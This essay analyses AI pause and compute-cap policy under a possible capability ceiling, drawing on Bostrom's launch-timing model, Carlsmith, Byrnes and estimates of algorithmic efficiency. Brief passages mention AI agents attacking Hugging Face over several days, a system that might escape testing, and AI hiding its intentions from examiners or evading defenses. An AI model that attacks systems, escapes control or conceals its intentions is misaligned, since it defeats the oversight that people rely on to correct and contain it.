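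Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, which is a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. One example is phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email to steal a password. A model that writes a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a thief, so the better defenses are mail filters, safer browsers and trained staff. They also point out that for years automated tools have found software flaws far faster than people can. Anyone could download these tools, but they became mainly defensive because programmers used them on their own code first. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful. When internet attacks were new, 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites, and AI could give attackers the advantage again for a while.

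### Choosing a policy when experts disagree

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that experts will ever agree about AI's future. They also reject the usual response to such disagreement, multiplying each outcome's value by its probability. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier accidents, but AI catastrophe has no comparable record, and forecasters' estimates can differ by orders of magnitude. Compromising between the opposing views doesn't work either, because a measure that protects against one danger may make the other worse.

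They propose two tests instead. A policy should be robust, meaning that it still helps, or at least does no harm, if the assumptions behind it are wrong. It should also be acceptable to people with a wide range of values, so governments should avoid restricting freedom on grounds that reasonable people can reject. They describe three groups of policies as "no regret":

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press and fair labor markets
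- building knowledge and skill, through research funding, transparency rules and technical staff in government
- preparing for specific harms, through early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and AI tools for defenders

A no-regret policy does no net harm under a low ceiling, so H in the break-even formula is zero or negative. Any chance of a high ceiling then justifies the policy, provided it would do some good in that case. This avoids the argument over probabilities, but it can't settle the hard cases. A training ban fails the robustness test because it does harm if the ceiling is low. Narayanan and Kapoor's fourth group of policies, which includes publishing model weights and encouraging competition, fails if the ceiling is high, since by their own account it could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend pursuing these policies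 cautiously and being ready to change course. But nobody can recall published weights, so a government that changed its mind might be too late.

### The reply from people who expect superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, whose researchers wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years, answers in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expects recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and to produce AI that can get around ordinary defenses. Mail filters and audits work because most attackers are weak and defenders can trust their own tools. Neither condition would hold against a hostile superintelligence, which might itself be one of those tools.

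AI Futures Project also objects to how Narayanan and Kapoor treat a catastrophic failure of alignment. They call this risk speculative because further research might show that it is zero. AI Futures Project replies that nuclear war is hard to forecast too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16% to 40%, and nobody takes that as a reason to ignore the danger. In early March 2020, some commentators dismissed the possibility of a COVID pandemic because it depended on unproven assumptions. Governments that waited for proof lost the time when preparation would have been most useful.

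This reply is convincing if the ceiling is high, because resilience alone would be a poor plan against a system that can outthink everyone who maintains the defenses. But AI Futures Project grants that ordinary controls might work indefinitely if AI stayed weak and did not act on its own. The two camps therefore disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, and much less about what to do if capabilities level off. *AI is not normal technology*, another reply, rejects the view that AI is a normal technology but says the policies favored by people who hold that view may be right, because defenders will need powerful AI to keep up with attackers.

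Members of both camps listed their shared positions in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025. They want developers to disclose their safety measures and independent auditors to test models during and after training. They also want governments to hire people who understand the technology and to watch for companies making rapid gains in secret.

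They also agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could do virtually everything that top human experts can. Until then, they thought, it would mostly be a tool that couldn't work alone for long. The attack on Hugging Face already doesn't fit that description well, since the agents kept it going for days. Both camps also expected that AI still wouldn't be able to make scientific discoveries independently in early 2029, but the mathematical results of 2026 count against that. If capabilities levelled off where they were in late 2026, the world would therefore have more dangerous AI than either camp had in mind when it called weaker AI normal.

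### If only language models level off

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn the way a brain does, has long expected language models to fall short of transforming the world. He also expects another method to succeed, which would mean a plateau under a high ceiling.

Byrnes argued in 2023 that a pause on giant training runs is probably good if dangerous AI will be a language model, and probably counterproductive if it will be something very different. In the second case, dangerous AI would need a better algorithm, and researchers who can't train larger models may put more effort into finding one. A critic replied that better language models would speed up all research, including the search for their successor, so a pause would slow that search too. Byrnes thought language models would help modestly, as other programming tools do, and said he wasn't very confident about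 the overall effect.

In *Foom and Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes explains why rules based on large training runs could miss the successor. He points out that the human brain learns to do science and run companies even though its design is fairly simple and evolution did not tailor it to either. From his estimate of the brain's computation, he guesses that an AI as capable as a person could be trained from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card, perhaps in a couple of weeks. If such a card completes 10^14 useful operations a second, it would need about three years to reach 10^22 operations, the lowest threshold in the MIRI draft. Fifty cards running for two weeks would stay below it.

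Byrnes thinks that tens of thousands of people and organizations could then train such a system, and that inspecting every giant data center would help only slightly. There might be little warning, because he expects the method to go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence within two years. He also worries that campaigns against language models help researchers working on the alternative, who can present their work as safer.

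Byrnes's premise that language models will fall short looks weaker after 2026. *Foom and Doom 1* describes existing human knowledge as a natural ceiling for systems that learn mainly by imitating human text. It also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as a problem nobody had solved despite a million-dollar prize. In July 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt wrote that an AI proof of it was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon (quoted in Willison 2025). A proof found with AI arrived in November 2026, so at least in mathematics, AI has gone beyond what people already knew.

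Byrnes has since narrowed his claim. In June 2026 he wrote that he regretted the word "plateau", because language models might keep improving at some things, as chess programs do, while staying bad at others that matter more. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he argues that language models can't learn a deep set of new concepts while they work, because their weights stay fixed. He predicts that a model trained without any linear algebra could not learn to extend the subject from textbooks, however long it reasoned, but nobody has run the experiment. Critics reply that a model could write better and better explanations for itself, or that developers could keep updating its weights. The Hugging Face agents, which organized a long project without human managers, make his claim harder to believe, but their project lasted days, and running a company takes years.

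Faster progress in language models may even make the policy problem more urgent, because these models could help discover the successor. Byrnes expects people to do most of that work, but a successor invented by AI could fall below a compute threshold just as easily.

Large training runs may still matter after a change of method, however. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's law to estimate how soon a change could come. If the last comparable advance is T years old, the chance that the next one arrives within t years is t/(T + t). The network design behind language models is nine years old, which gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. Alexander also argues, independently of this very rough estimate, that leading companies already own enormous data centers and could give a promising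 new method all the compute it could use.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that many past improvements to language models helped more when developers used more compute. If the same is true of the successor to language models, its most capable versions will still come from large runs, and a compute limit will restrict them. If Byrnes is right about the gaming card, only rules based on what a model can do would cover the successor, and regulators would first have to find whoever trained it.

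The following table assumes a true low ceiling, with no better method waiting above it.

| Instrument | Remaining function under a low ceiling |
|---|---|
| Compute cap above the ceiling | None, except to prevent wasted spending |
| Compute cap below the ceiling | Delays the last gains in ability, harmful and useful alike |
| Pause on larger runs, once models have reached the ceiling | Almost none |
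| Compute threshold below the ceiling | Identifies developers who must test models and report incidents |
| Chip controls | Limit how many copies of a model a government or group can run |
| Monitoring and isolation of agents | Catch or contain agents that act against instructions |
| Audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection | Reveal failures that companies might otherwise keep to themselves |
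| Software repairs and screening of DNA orders | Reduce the harm from any model, whoever trained it |

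## What does a pause cost, and is it cheaper if the ceiling is low?

A pause delays the benefits of better AI, such as new medicines and cheaper services. It can also leave companies with data centers they can no longer use as planned. Governments have to enforce it with inspectors and perhaps surveillance. A pause meant to last three years might also never end. If the ceiling is low, the delayed benefits are much smaller, because superintelligence would not have arrived anyway, but the inspectors cost about the same.

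### What each kind of limit holds up

A cap on training leaves existing models in use, so programmers, hospitals and other customers keep their current benefits and wait only for better models. Developers can also switch many of their chips from training to inference, so the chips keep earning money. Calero notes that final training runs use only about a tenth of developers' research and development compute, although that figure comes mainly from one estimate for one company in one year.

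The other nine-tenths goes into experiments, failed runs, making training data and similar work. Calero would cap this too, because most new methods come from it. A cap on research compute would therefore delay more future benefits than a cap on training runs alone. It would also be harder to enforce, because research consists of many small jobs that a company could record as customer use, whereas a large training run is conspicuous. A company could also split itself in two and claim two allowances.

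Calero would keep a hard cap on training as a backstop and, below it, tax research compute at a rate that rises with the amount used. A tax gives regulators a better idea of what the limit will cost, because a company with a valuable enough use for more compute can pay for it. If regulators set a cap too low by mistake, they could cripple the industry.

A moratorium on new data centers delays the use of AI as much as its development. If demand for existing models keeps growing, prices rise or customers wait. Calero objects that this slows the spread of weaker AI, which brings economic benefits and gives institutions a chance to adapt before stronger AI arrives. A moratorium also holds back specialized systems that pose little risk, such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. Under a low ceiling, a data-center moratorium could continue to block large benefits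 even after a training cap blocked almost none, because most of the remaining gains would come from running finished models more widely.

Counting stranded investment as a separate cost of a pause partly counts the same loss twice. Money that a company has spent on a data center is gone whether or not there is a pause. The world loses the work the data center would have done, and the purchase price should not be added to the value of that work. But a sudden halt can do further damage if the owners borrowed the money. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned of growing risks from debt, including borrowing for AI, and one of its officials listed an AI-related fall in stock markets among the dangers, as Kurtenbach (2026) reports in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*. If the ceiling is low, companies that built for ever larger training runs will get less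 than they expected even without a pause, and an early halt could save them some money.

### Enforcement gets more expensive with time

Governments decide how much to spend on enforcement based on what they fear, and they can fear superintelligence even if it is impossible. A low ceiling would make enforcement cheaper only if rivals knew about it and lost interest in cheating.

Carlsmith finds even monitoring chips and data centers somewhat scary. Governments would need surveillance he considers much scarier to be confident that nobody anywhere was secretly improving algorithms. He thinks limits on compute might be enough for a pause of a few years.

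A longer pause could become harder to enforce as computation gets cheaper. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett (2023) uses an estimate of the brain's computation to suggest that it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about 10^24 operations, or around $1 million of computation at 2023 prices. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban made hardware about ten times as expensive, ordinary progress could bring the price back down within a decade or so, and inspectors would then have to watch far more buyers. Barnett concludes that sustaining a pause for more than a few decades might require a global police state, although he calls this uncertain.

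One critic replied in the essay's comments that people and governments would almost certainly give up a pause before it led to totalitarianism, so a pause adds very little to that risk. Barnett answered that about a quarter of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies. If the critic is right, surveillance is a smaller drawback than it looks, but supporters of a pause can't count on it lasting for decades.

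### Bostrom's model of the cost in lives

Under a high ceiling, people could die during a pause who would otherwise have been saved. About 170,000 people die every day, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects that a safe superintelligence could cure disease and reverse aging. He thinks building superintelligence is more like having a dangerous operation for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient than like playing Russian roulette, a common comparison.

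His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone. A person's yearly risk of death is m0 without superintelligence and m1 after a successful launch, and a year of life has quality q0 before and q1 after. Someone whose yearly risk stays constant at m can expect to live 1/m more years. Life without a launch is therefore worth q0/m0, and a launch is worth (1 − x) × q1/m1. Launching gives people more good years on average if

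x < 1 − q0·m1/(q1·m0).

Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, so their death rate, m0, is 1/40, or 2.5% a year. After a successful launch, he assumes everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives them roughly 1,400 more years. If quality of life doesn't improve, the limit on acceptable extinction risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. On these assumptions, people should accept a 90% chance of extinction in return for a 10% chance of living about 1,400 more years.

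The limit falls quickly as the gain in life expectancy shrinks. Bostrom also considers a launch that raises life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, perhaps because aging continues. The limit is then 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If AI added only one year, the limit would be 2.4%. So if the ceiling is low, people have little reason to risk their lives for better AI, but better AI is also much less likely to kill them.

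### How long he would wait

In practice, developers can also launch later, after more safety work. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at p0 and falls by a fraction g each year, and let r = −ln(1 − g), which is the same rate expressed continuously. While people wait, some of them die of other causes. Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes after

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)] years,

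or immediately if this number is negative. With Bostrom's values for m0 and m1, the formula gives these delays in years:

| Risk at the start | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 20% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 7.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 95% | 31.4 | 15.5 | 10.2 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

The best delay is usually less than ten years, and both very slow and very fast safety progress tend to shorten it. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, a year of waiting removes half a percentage point of risk while 2.5% of people die, so waiting does more harm than good. If the risk falls by 90% a year, most of it is gone within two years, and waiting longer gains little. Long delays make sense when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow but still useful. If safety work achieved nothing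 and the risk was above 97%, it would be best never to launch.

Even after the best delay, a lot of risk can remain. If the risk falls by 10% a year, people in this model should launch once it is down to about 19%.

Other assumptions change the delays without changing the pattern much. In the case where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, valuing each future year 3% less than the one before lengthens the delay from 9.4 years to 11.3, because centuries of extra life count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the delay shrinks to 6.7 years. People who dislike gambling with their lives should wait somewhat longer, while those who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from an early launch.

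A medical breakthrough would change the answer more. Bostrom thinks that if people became confident that a treatment would soon remove 90% of age-related decline, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch, since most people now alive could expect to live that long.

### His case for pausing late

Bostrom doubts that safety research will progress at a constant rate. Before developers can build the final system, researchers can only work on weaker ones and guess which results will carry over. Once the final system exists, they can study it directly, restrict what it can do and use it to help with the research. He expects very rapid progress for the first few weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out.

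Under these assumptions, the best plan often includes a pause of a few months to a few years between building the system and deploying it widely. Speeding up the earlier stage can also be better, because the productive stage then starts sooner.

This reasoning counts against a compute cap that takes effect years before AI becomes dangerous, and it is much like Calero's reason for preferring to slow down inside his critical window. But it depends on developers being able to keep a finished system under control while they study it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. If a much more capable system escaped in the same way, the pause before deployment would come too late.

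### Whose lives and wishes count

Bostrom says before presenting his first model that he counts only people now alive and leaves the interests of future generations to later work. This choice matters more than any number in the model. Barnett recalls an essay from two decades earlier in which Bostrom considered everyone who might ever live and concluded that a delay of more than 10 million years could be justified if it cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

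In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's new paper reckless. He complains that restricting the analysis to living people lets Bostrom disown the conclusion whenever someone objects, while policymakers may still take it literally. Bostrom writes that the analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy, but he also offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a possible practical lesson.

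Häggström also objects that the model measures well-being and mostly ignores what people want, even though many people care about future generations. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. Carlsmith similarly argues that if Bostrom's model described people's interests correctly, people should be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives, and they plainly aren't.

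Finally, Häggström points out that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence. This objection holds whatever the life expectancies turn out to be, because people may have no right to make a bet for others even if it is good on average. A long pause also imposes a decision on people without their consent, including those too old to outlive it, but it doesn't risk killing everyone at once.

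### Carlsmith's test for one more year

Carlsmith offers a simpler test for delay that can also account for future generations. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk from AI by more than the background risk people face during that year. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, so an individual's background risk is about 0.75%. For civilization as a whole, he uses 0.1% a year, or roughly a 10% chance per century of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. He assumes that a safe superintelligence would remove both risks, which makes delay look as bad as possible.

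Suppose the risk from AI is 20% and safety work cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year. The first year of delay removes two percentage points, far more than either background risk (0.75 or 0.1 points a year). After about nine years, the yearly reduction drops below 0.75 points, and a government that cared only about people now alive would stop waiting. One that cared only about the survival of civilization would wait about 28 years, until the reduction drops below 0.1 points.

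Bostrom's formula gives a delay of only eight months for the same starting risk and rate of progress. Most of the gap comes from his background death rate of 2.5% a year, which Carlsmith considers much too high. Bostrom gets this rate by spreading deaths evenly over 40 years of remaining life, as if a child and an 85-year-old were equally likely to die in a given year. Deaths are concentrated in old age, so far fewer people die in any one year than his figure implies. For a delay of a few years, a rate of 0.75% is more accurate. Over several decades, the people now alive would grow old, and their yearly risk would rise toward Bostrom's figure and eventually past it.

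Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily pass the test for some years, though perhaps not for decades. He also uses the test to argue against supporters of a pause who would wait even if the risk were 1% or less, or who would demand something like a formal proof of safety before lifting the limit. Once the remaining risk is small, another year can't reduce it by much, and the world stays exposed to other dangers. A pause can also make those dangers worse, for example if existing AI helps more and more people make biological weapons while everyone waits.

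Under a low ceiling, a pause neither prevents a hostile superintelligence nor postpones a cure for aging, so its benefits and losses are both far smaller. The decision then depends on whether the cyberattacks and other harms that a pause might prevent outweigh the income it delays.

### The bill in money

The delayed income is fairly easy to calculate under a low ceiling, because the gains from AI eventually stop growing. Suppose that AI at the ceiling will one day add an amount b to world output every year. At first the gain is small, and it rises to b as people adopt the technology. A pause of D years moves this whole path D years into the future. Think of b as made up of many thin slices, each of which would have started on some date and then continued. Every slice now starts D years late, so the total loss is

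D × b.

The loss from a pause is the same whether adoption would have taken five years or 50. A fast recovery after the pause would reduce the loss, as would giving less weight to later years. The formula doesn't work if AI can keep improving without limit, because there is no final yearly gain to put into it.

In the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* of April 2026, projected world output for the year is about $126 trillion at market exchange rates. A three-year pause would then cost:

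- about $3.8 trillion, or 3% of one year's output, if the delayed improvements would eventually add 1% to output
- about $38 trillion, or 30% of one year's output, if they would add 10%

With 8 billion people in the world, that comes to roughly $470 or $4,700 each over the whole pause.

According to Kurtenbach, the IMF expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, after 3.5% in 2025. At the 2026 rate, a lasting gain of 1% equals about four months of total growth, and a gain of 10% about three years. If AI caused a third of that growth each year, it would take about a decade to add 10%.

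However, AI's actual effect on growth in these two years is a poor guide to b. IMF economists say the AI boom is offsetting the damage from expensive oil and gas, and the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* credits AI-driven demand with raising growth in countries in the technology supply chain. That growth comes from spending on chips and equipment, whereas b measures the later gains from using AI. A data-center moratorium would cut that spending almost at once, and the countries that sell the equipment would be affected first.

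Under the formula, the cost also depends heavily on the kind of limit. Suppose existing models would eventually add 8% to world output once everyone who could benefit was using them, and better models would add another 2% before capabilities leveled off. A three-year cap on training would delay only the 2%, at a cost of about $7.6 trillion. A moratorium of the same length that stopped all further adoption would delay the full 10% and cost $38 trillion. If capabilities had already leveled off, the training cap would delay nothing, but the moratorium would still cost about $30 trillion. A real moratorium would cost less, because existing data centers would keep running and serve more people as methods improved.

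A premature pause may also do political harm. Bostrom warns that people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. This is even more likely if progress flattens for a while, because people could mistake a plateau in one method for a true ceiling and then reject the next limit on AI development just as a better method arrives.

### Pauses that ended and pauses that did not

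The calculation changes if a pause doesn't end on time. In 2023 Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would restrict advanced AI for a very long time. He meant legal limits, with no predictable end, that delay AI able to do nearly all intellectual work cheaply by more than ten years compared with an unregulated market. The estimate covers every route to such restrictions, so it isn't the chance that any particular pause would become permanent.

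A research moratorium can end quickly. In July 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as experience suggested the dangers were smaller than many had feared.

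By contrast, Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium, announced after the Fukushima accident in 2011, became part of a plan to abandon nuclear energy. The country closed its last reactors in 2023. The United States never banned nuclear plants, but its nuclear capacity has been roughly flat since 1990. Barnett attributes this partly to regulators who could keep tightening the rules without an obvious limit. Construction costs and cheap natural gas also contributed, so the American case is weaker evidence about regulation than the German case is about moratoriums.

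The biologists had requested the pause themselves and wanted to get back to work. They had stopped only certain experiments and could learn about the danger from safer ones. In Germany, a large movement had opposed nuclear power for decades and did not want the pause to end. People who fear for their jobs might also want to keep a pause on AI, for reasons unrelated to safety.

Barnett thinks governments would probably extend a temporary pause by default. Many people worry that an AI could hide its intentions even under close examination, and he doubts that companies could prove otherwise within six months, or perhaps within decades. A growing overhang would give officials another reason to hesitate. Bostrom adds that the people in charge of a launch could postpone it each time the date arrived, just as someone who has resolved to swim may keep putting it off at the edge of cold water.

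Bostrom thinks the danger also depends on who pauses. If a leading company stops to do extra safety work, the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, especially if a popular movement against AI brought it about. A strictly enforced worldwide ban is the most likely to become permanent, since no country would be left to continue development. Carlsmith doubts that even a worldwide ban would last forever, because he expects some AI development to evade any real system of restraint.

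Even a small chance of a very long pause can account for most of the expected cost. Suppose a planned three-year pause has a 90% chance of ending on time and a 10% chance of lasting 50 years. The average length is then 7.7 years, and if the delayed improvements are worth 1% of world output, the expected loss rises from $3.8 trillion to $9.7 trillion. A training cap set above the ceiling delays no improvements, so b is zero and even a permanent cap costs only enforcement and compliance.

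## How fast do algorithmic efficiency gains weaken a compute limit?

Even if nobody breaks a compute limit, it weakens every year as methods and data improve. How long it stays effective depends on how fast they improve.

### How much time a cap buys

Researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If a new method reaches the same test score with a third of the operations, efficiency has risen threefold. Let g be the yearly gain, so g = 3 means the compute needed falls to a third each year.

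Suppose a pause freezes the leading models at a level that takes C operations to reach. After t years of better methods, the same level takes only C/g^t. A group outside the pause with a share s of the leaders' compute can spend sC operations, so it catches up when C/g^t = sC. Solving for t gives

t = ln(1/s)/ln(g) years.

| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Years to catch up with 10% of the leaders' compute | Years to catch up with 1% |
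|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 8.8 | 17.6 |
| 1.6× | 4.9 | 9.8 |
| 3× | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 10× | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 20× | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 60× | 0.6 | 1.1 |

Each further tenfold cut in a rival's compute adds the same amount of time to its delay. Chip controls that leave a rival with 1% of the leaders' compute therefore delay it only twice as long as controls that leave it with 10%.

The formula assumes that the group learns about the new methods, and that methods can keep improving, which may not hold near a ceiling. It also holds the group's compute fixed, although chips are getting cheaper. The research organization Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the performance a dollar buys has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. A group that can buy new chips on a constant budget gains from both trends, and at g = 3 its catch-up times shrink to about 1.5 and 3.1 years.

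A cheater can also finish sooner by waiting for better methods before training. Under the MIRI draft's assumptions, 1,000 hidden chips would need more than three years to complete 10^26 operations. At g = 3, a group with those chips could wait 14 months, train for 11, and have a model as good as one that takes 10^26 operations today. The whole project would take about two years, or 13 months at g = 20.

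Developers who obey a cap also benefit from better methods. Suppose that a dangerous model would take 100 times the compute of today's largest run with today's methods, and that a cap limits all runs to the size of today's largest. At g = 3, developers who obey the cap would build the dangerous model after 4.2 years. Without the cap, they would also enlarge their runs by 5× a year, on Epoch AI's figures, and would build it after 1.7 years. The cap therefore delays the model by 2.5 years. At g = 10, the delay would be only about ten months.

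### The estimates of g

The MIRI draft relies on an estimate of 3× a year from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, who analyzed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which adds up to a 22,000-fold gain over the period. The paper covers only pre-training. Ho's February 2026 review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives the 2024 estimate a 95% confidence interval of 1.5× to 64× a year.

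The range is so wide partly because developers often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy before anyone can use them to measure a long trend. The simplest method is to choose a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a trend line to them. Few models qualify at each level, so one unusual model can change the slope. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after a rival model, Grok 4, and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A trend line through those two models alone would imply that efficiency improves by a factor of more than 200 million a year.

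Ho's 2024 paper instead used a statistical model that related performance to compute and date. The model assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which is false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has criticized this assumption, and Ho calls the criticism potentially devastating because the true growth rate might be as low as a ninth of the estimate.

Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher figures. Scher, who was also first author of the MIRI draft, fitted trend lines to models released between 2023 and 2025, measuring ability by an average of ten benchmarks. He got about 60× a year when he gave more weight to the ability levels where he trusted the data, and the median across levels was 16×. His best guess after considering other evidence is 20×, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2×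 and 200×.

The rates at individual levels ran from about 2× to 30,000× a year, which one critic took as a sign that the method is unreliable. The critic also pointed out that developers of later models are more likely to have tuned them to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models do more of their computation after training, which a count of training compute misses. But the critic agreed that 3× is too low. Asked for a forecast, the critic expected the compute needed for a particular score to fall about 13-fold over the next year, while Scher expected 20-fold.

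Scher measures catch-up, which is how quickly developers can reproduce an ability that someone else already has. Followers know that the goal is possible, and they can use distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier language model and took 3% of the compute. The catch-up rate is the right one to use for a group trying to match a frontier that has stopped advancing. It probably overstates progress for legal developers working toward something new, because they have no better model to copy. So a cap that prevents the first dangerous model may hold for longer than Scher's figures suggest, while a cap imposed after such a model exists may fail quickly unless the model's owner restricts who can use it.

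Ho's best guess is that algorithmic efficiency across all of training, including the stages after pre-training, grows 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between 2× and 50×. Across that range, a group with 1% of the leaders' compute would need 1.2 to 6.6 years to catch up. One of his checks compares gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025, with GPT-3 from 2020. The two models used about the same training compute, but the newer one does much better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a gain of 2× to 5× a year.

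### Cheaper answers are not cheaper training

The price of using AI is easier to observe than training compute, and it has also fallen very fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell 13× a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. Prices fall 75× a year when an ability is new and 4.7× a year two years later, perhaps because companies can charge a premium until competitors arrive.

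Part of the fall in AI prices has nothing to do with algorithms. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found that the price of a given level of performance fell 5× to 10× a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They then looked only at open models, which sell for little more than the cost of the computation because anyone can run them. After they also removed the effect of cheaper hardware, the remaining fall was about 3× a year.

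That 3× happens to match the 2024 estimate for training, but it describes inference. Training and inference efficiency can even move in opposite directions. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, point out that developers use extra compute to train frontier models for far longer than would be efficient for their size, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterward.

A price that falls by a factor of 13 each year therefore doesn't mean that g is 13, and it is little help in estimating how long a training cap will last. But the part of the fall that comes from better algorithms matters for chip controls under a low ceiling, where they mainly serve to limit how many copies of a model someone can run. If the number of operations needed for each task falls by two-thirds every year, a government that loses 90% of its chips can do as much work as before after about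 2.1 years.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

If algorithmic efficiency rose 10× a year, it would improve a millionfold in six years. Ho finds this hard to believe because DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2 and its design isn't very different.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the innovations behind the supposed 22,000-fold gain. They took a small language model, swapped out its modern features one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to match its original performance. Most features made a difference of less than 2×, and all of them together less than 10×. Even with generous allowances for things they hadn't tested, such as better data, the total stayed below 100×.

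They then compared two network designs, the Transformer and its predecessor, the LSTM, at a range of sizes. Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017, and nearly all language models now use it. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

Scaling laws explain how this can happen, because the exponent b, which sets how fast error falls as compute grows, can differ between methods. If it is b1 for the old method and b2 for the new one, and the two do equally well at compute C0, then the new method's advantage at the scale where the old one needs C operations is

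(C/C0)^(1 − b1/b2).

When b1 and b2 are equal, the advantage does not change with C. If the exponent 1 − b1/b2 is 0.4, the advantage grows 2.5-fold each time C grows tenfold.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the training budgets of 2023. At that scale, the switch to Transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain. Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data, multiplies that by 3.7. Smaller innovations bring the total to 3,360×, leaving a factor of about 6.5 unexplained.

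On this account, measured efficiency can keep rising even when nobody invents anything. In one example, developers keep the same design and train it with more compute each year. Their models' efficiency rises 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays the same when measured against ordinary Transformers.

If most gains work this way, a cap on compute also slows efficiency growth, because developers can no longer get more from existing methods by making runs larger. Small developers' gains are also smaller than the average. At 10^16 operations, efficiency might improve only 20× over a decade, less than hardware does. And researchers limited to small runs may overlook methods whose benefits appear only at scale.

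### How much better a cap would then work

Using figures from an earlier version of the same paper, Forethought estimates that efficiency doubled about every seven months while compute was growing, but would have doubled only every 13 months with compute held at 10^18 operations. At the slower rate, a group with 1% of the leaders' compute would need about seven years to catch up instead of four. Even the slower gain comes mostly from one change, the switch to Transformers.

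Forethought concludes that a hard cap on training would work better than the MIRI draft assumes, and that the case for also banning research is weaker. By the same reasoning, a plan like *AI 2040*, which lets training runs grow but tries to slow algorithmic progress, would work worse. Even a badly built Transformer would now beat an LSTM by so much that researchers could hardly miss it. Forethought also warns that each new scale may make different improvements possible, so slow progress at one scale is weak evidence about progress at the next.

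Byrnes makes a more drastic claim in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He thinks that since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, changes to the core learning algorithm have made training perhaps ten times as efficient, a gain of about 30% a year. At that rate, a group with 1% of the leaders' compute would need more than 17 years to make up the difference. But he counts better training data separately, and a group trying to evade a cap can use that too. He also says he wrote the essay quickly and has no experience of training language models.

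Byrnes's own check gives a higher rate once data is included. The recent program nanochat can train a model that matches GPT-2 for $73, while training the original cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold saving combines 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from engineering and 8× from better data. Without the hardware savings, the gain is 100-fold over seven years, or about 1.9× a year.

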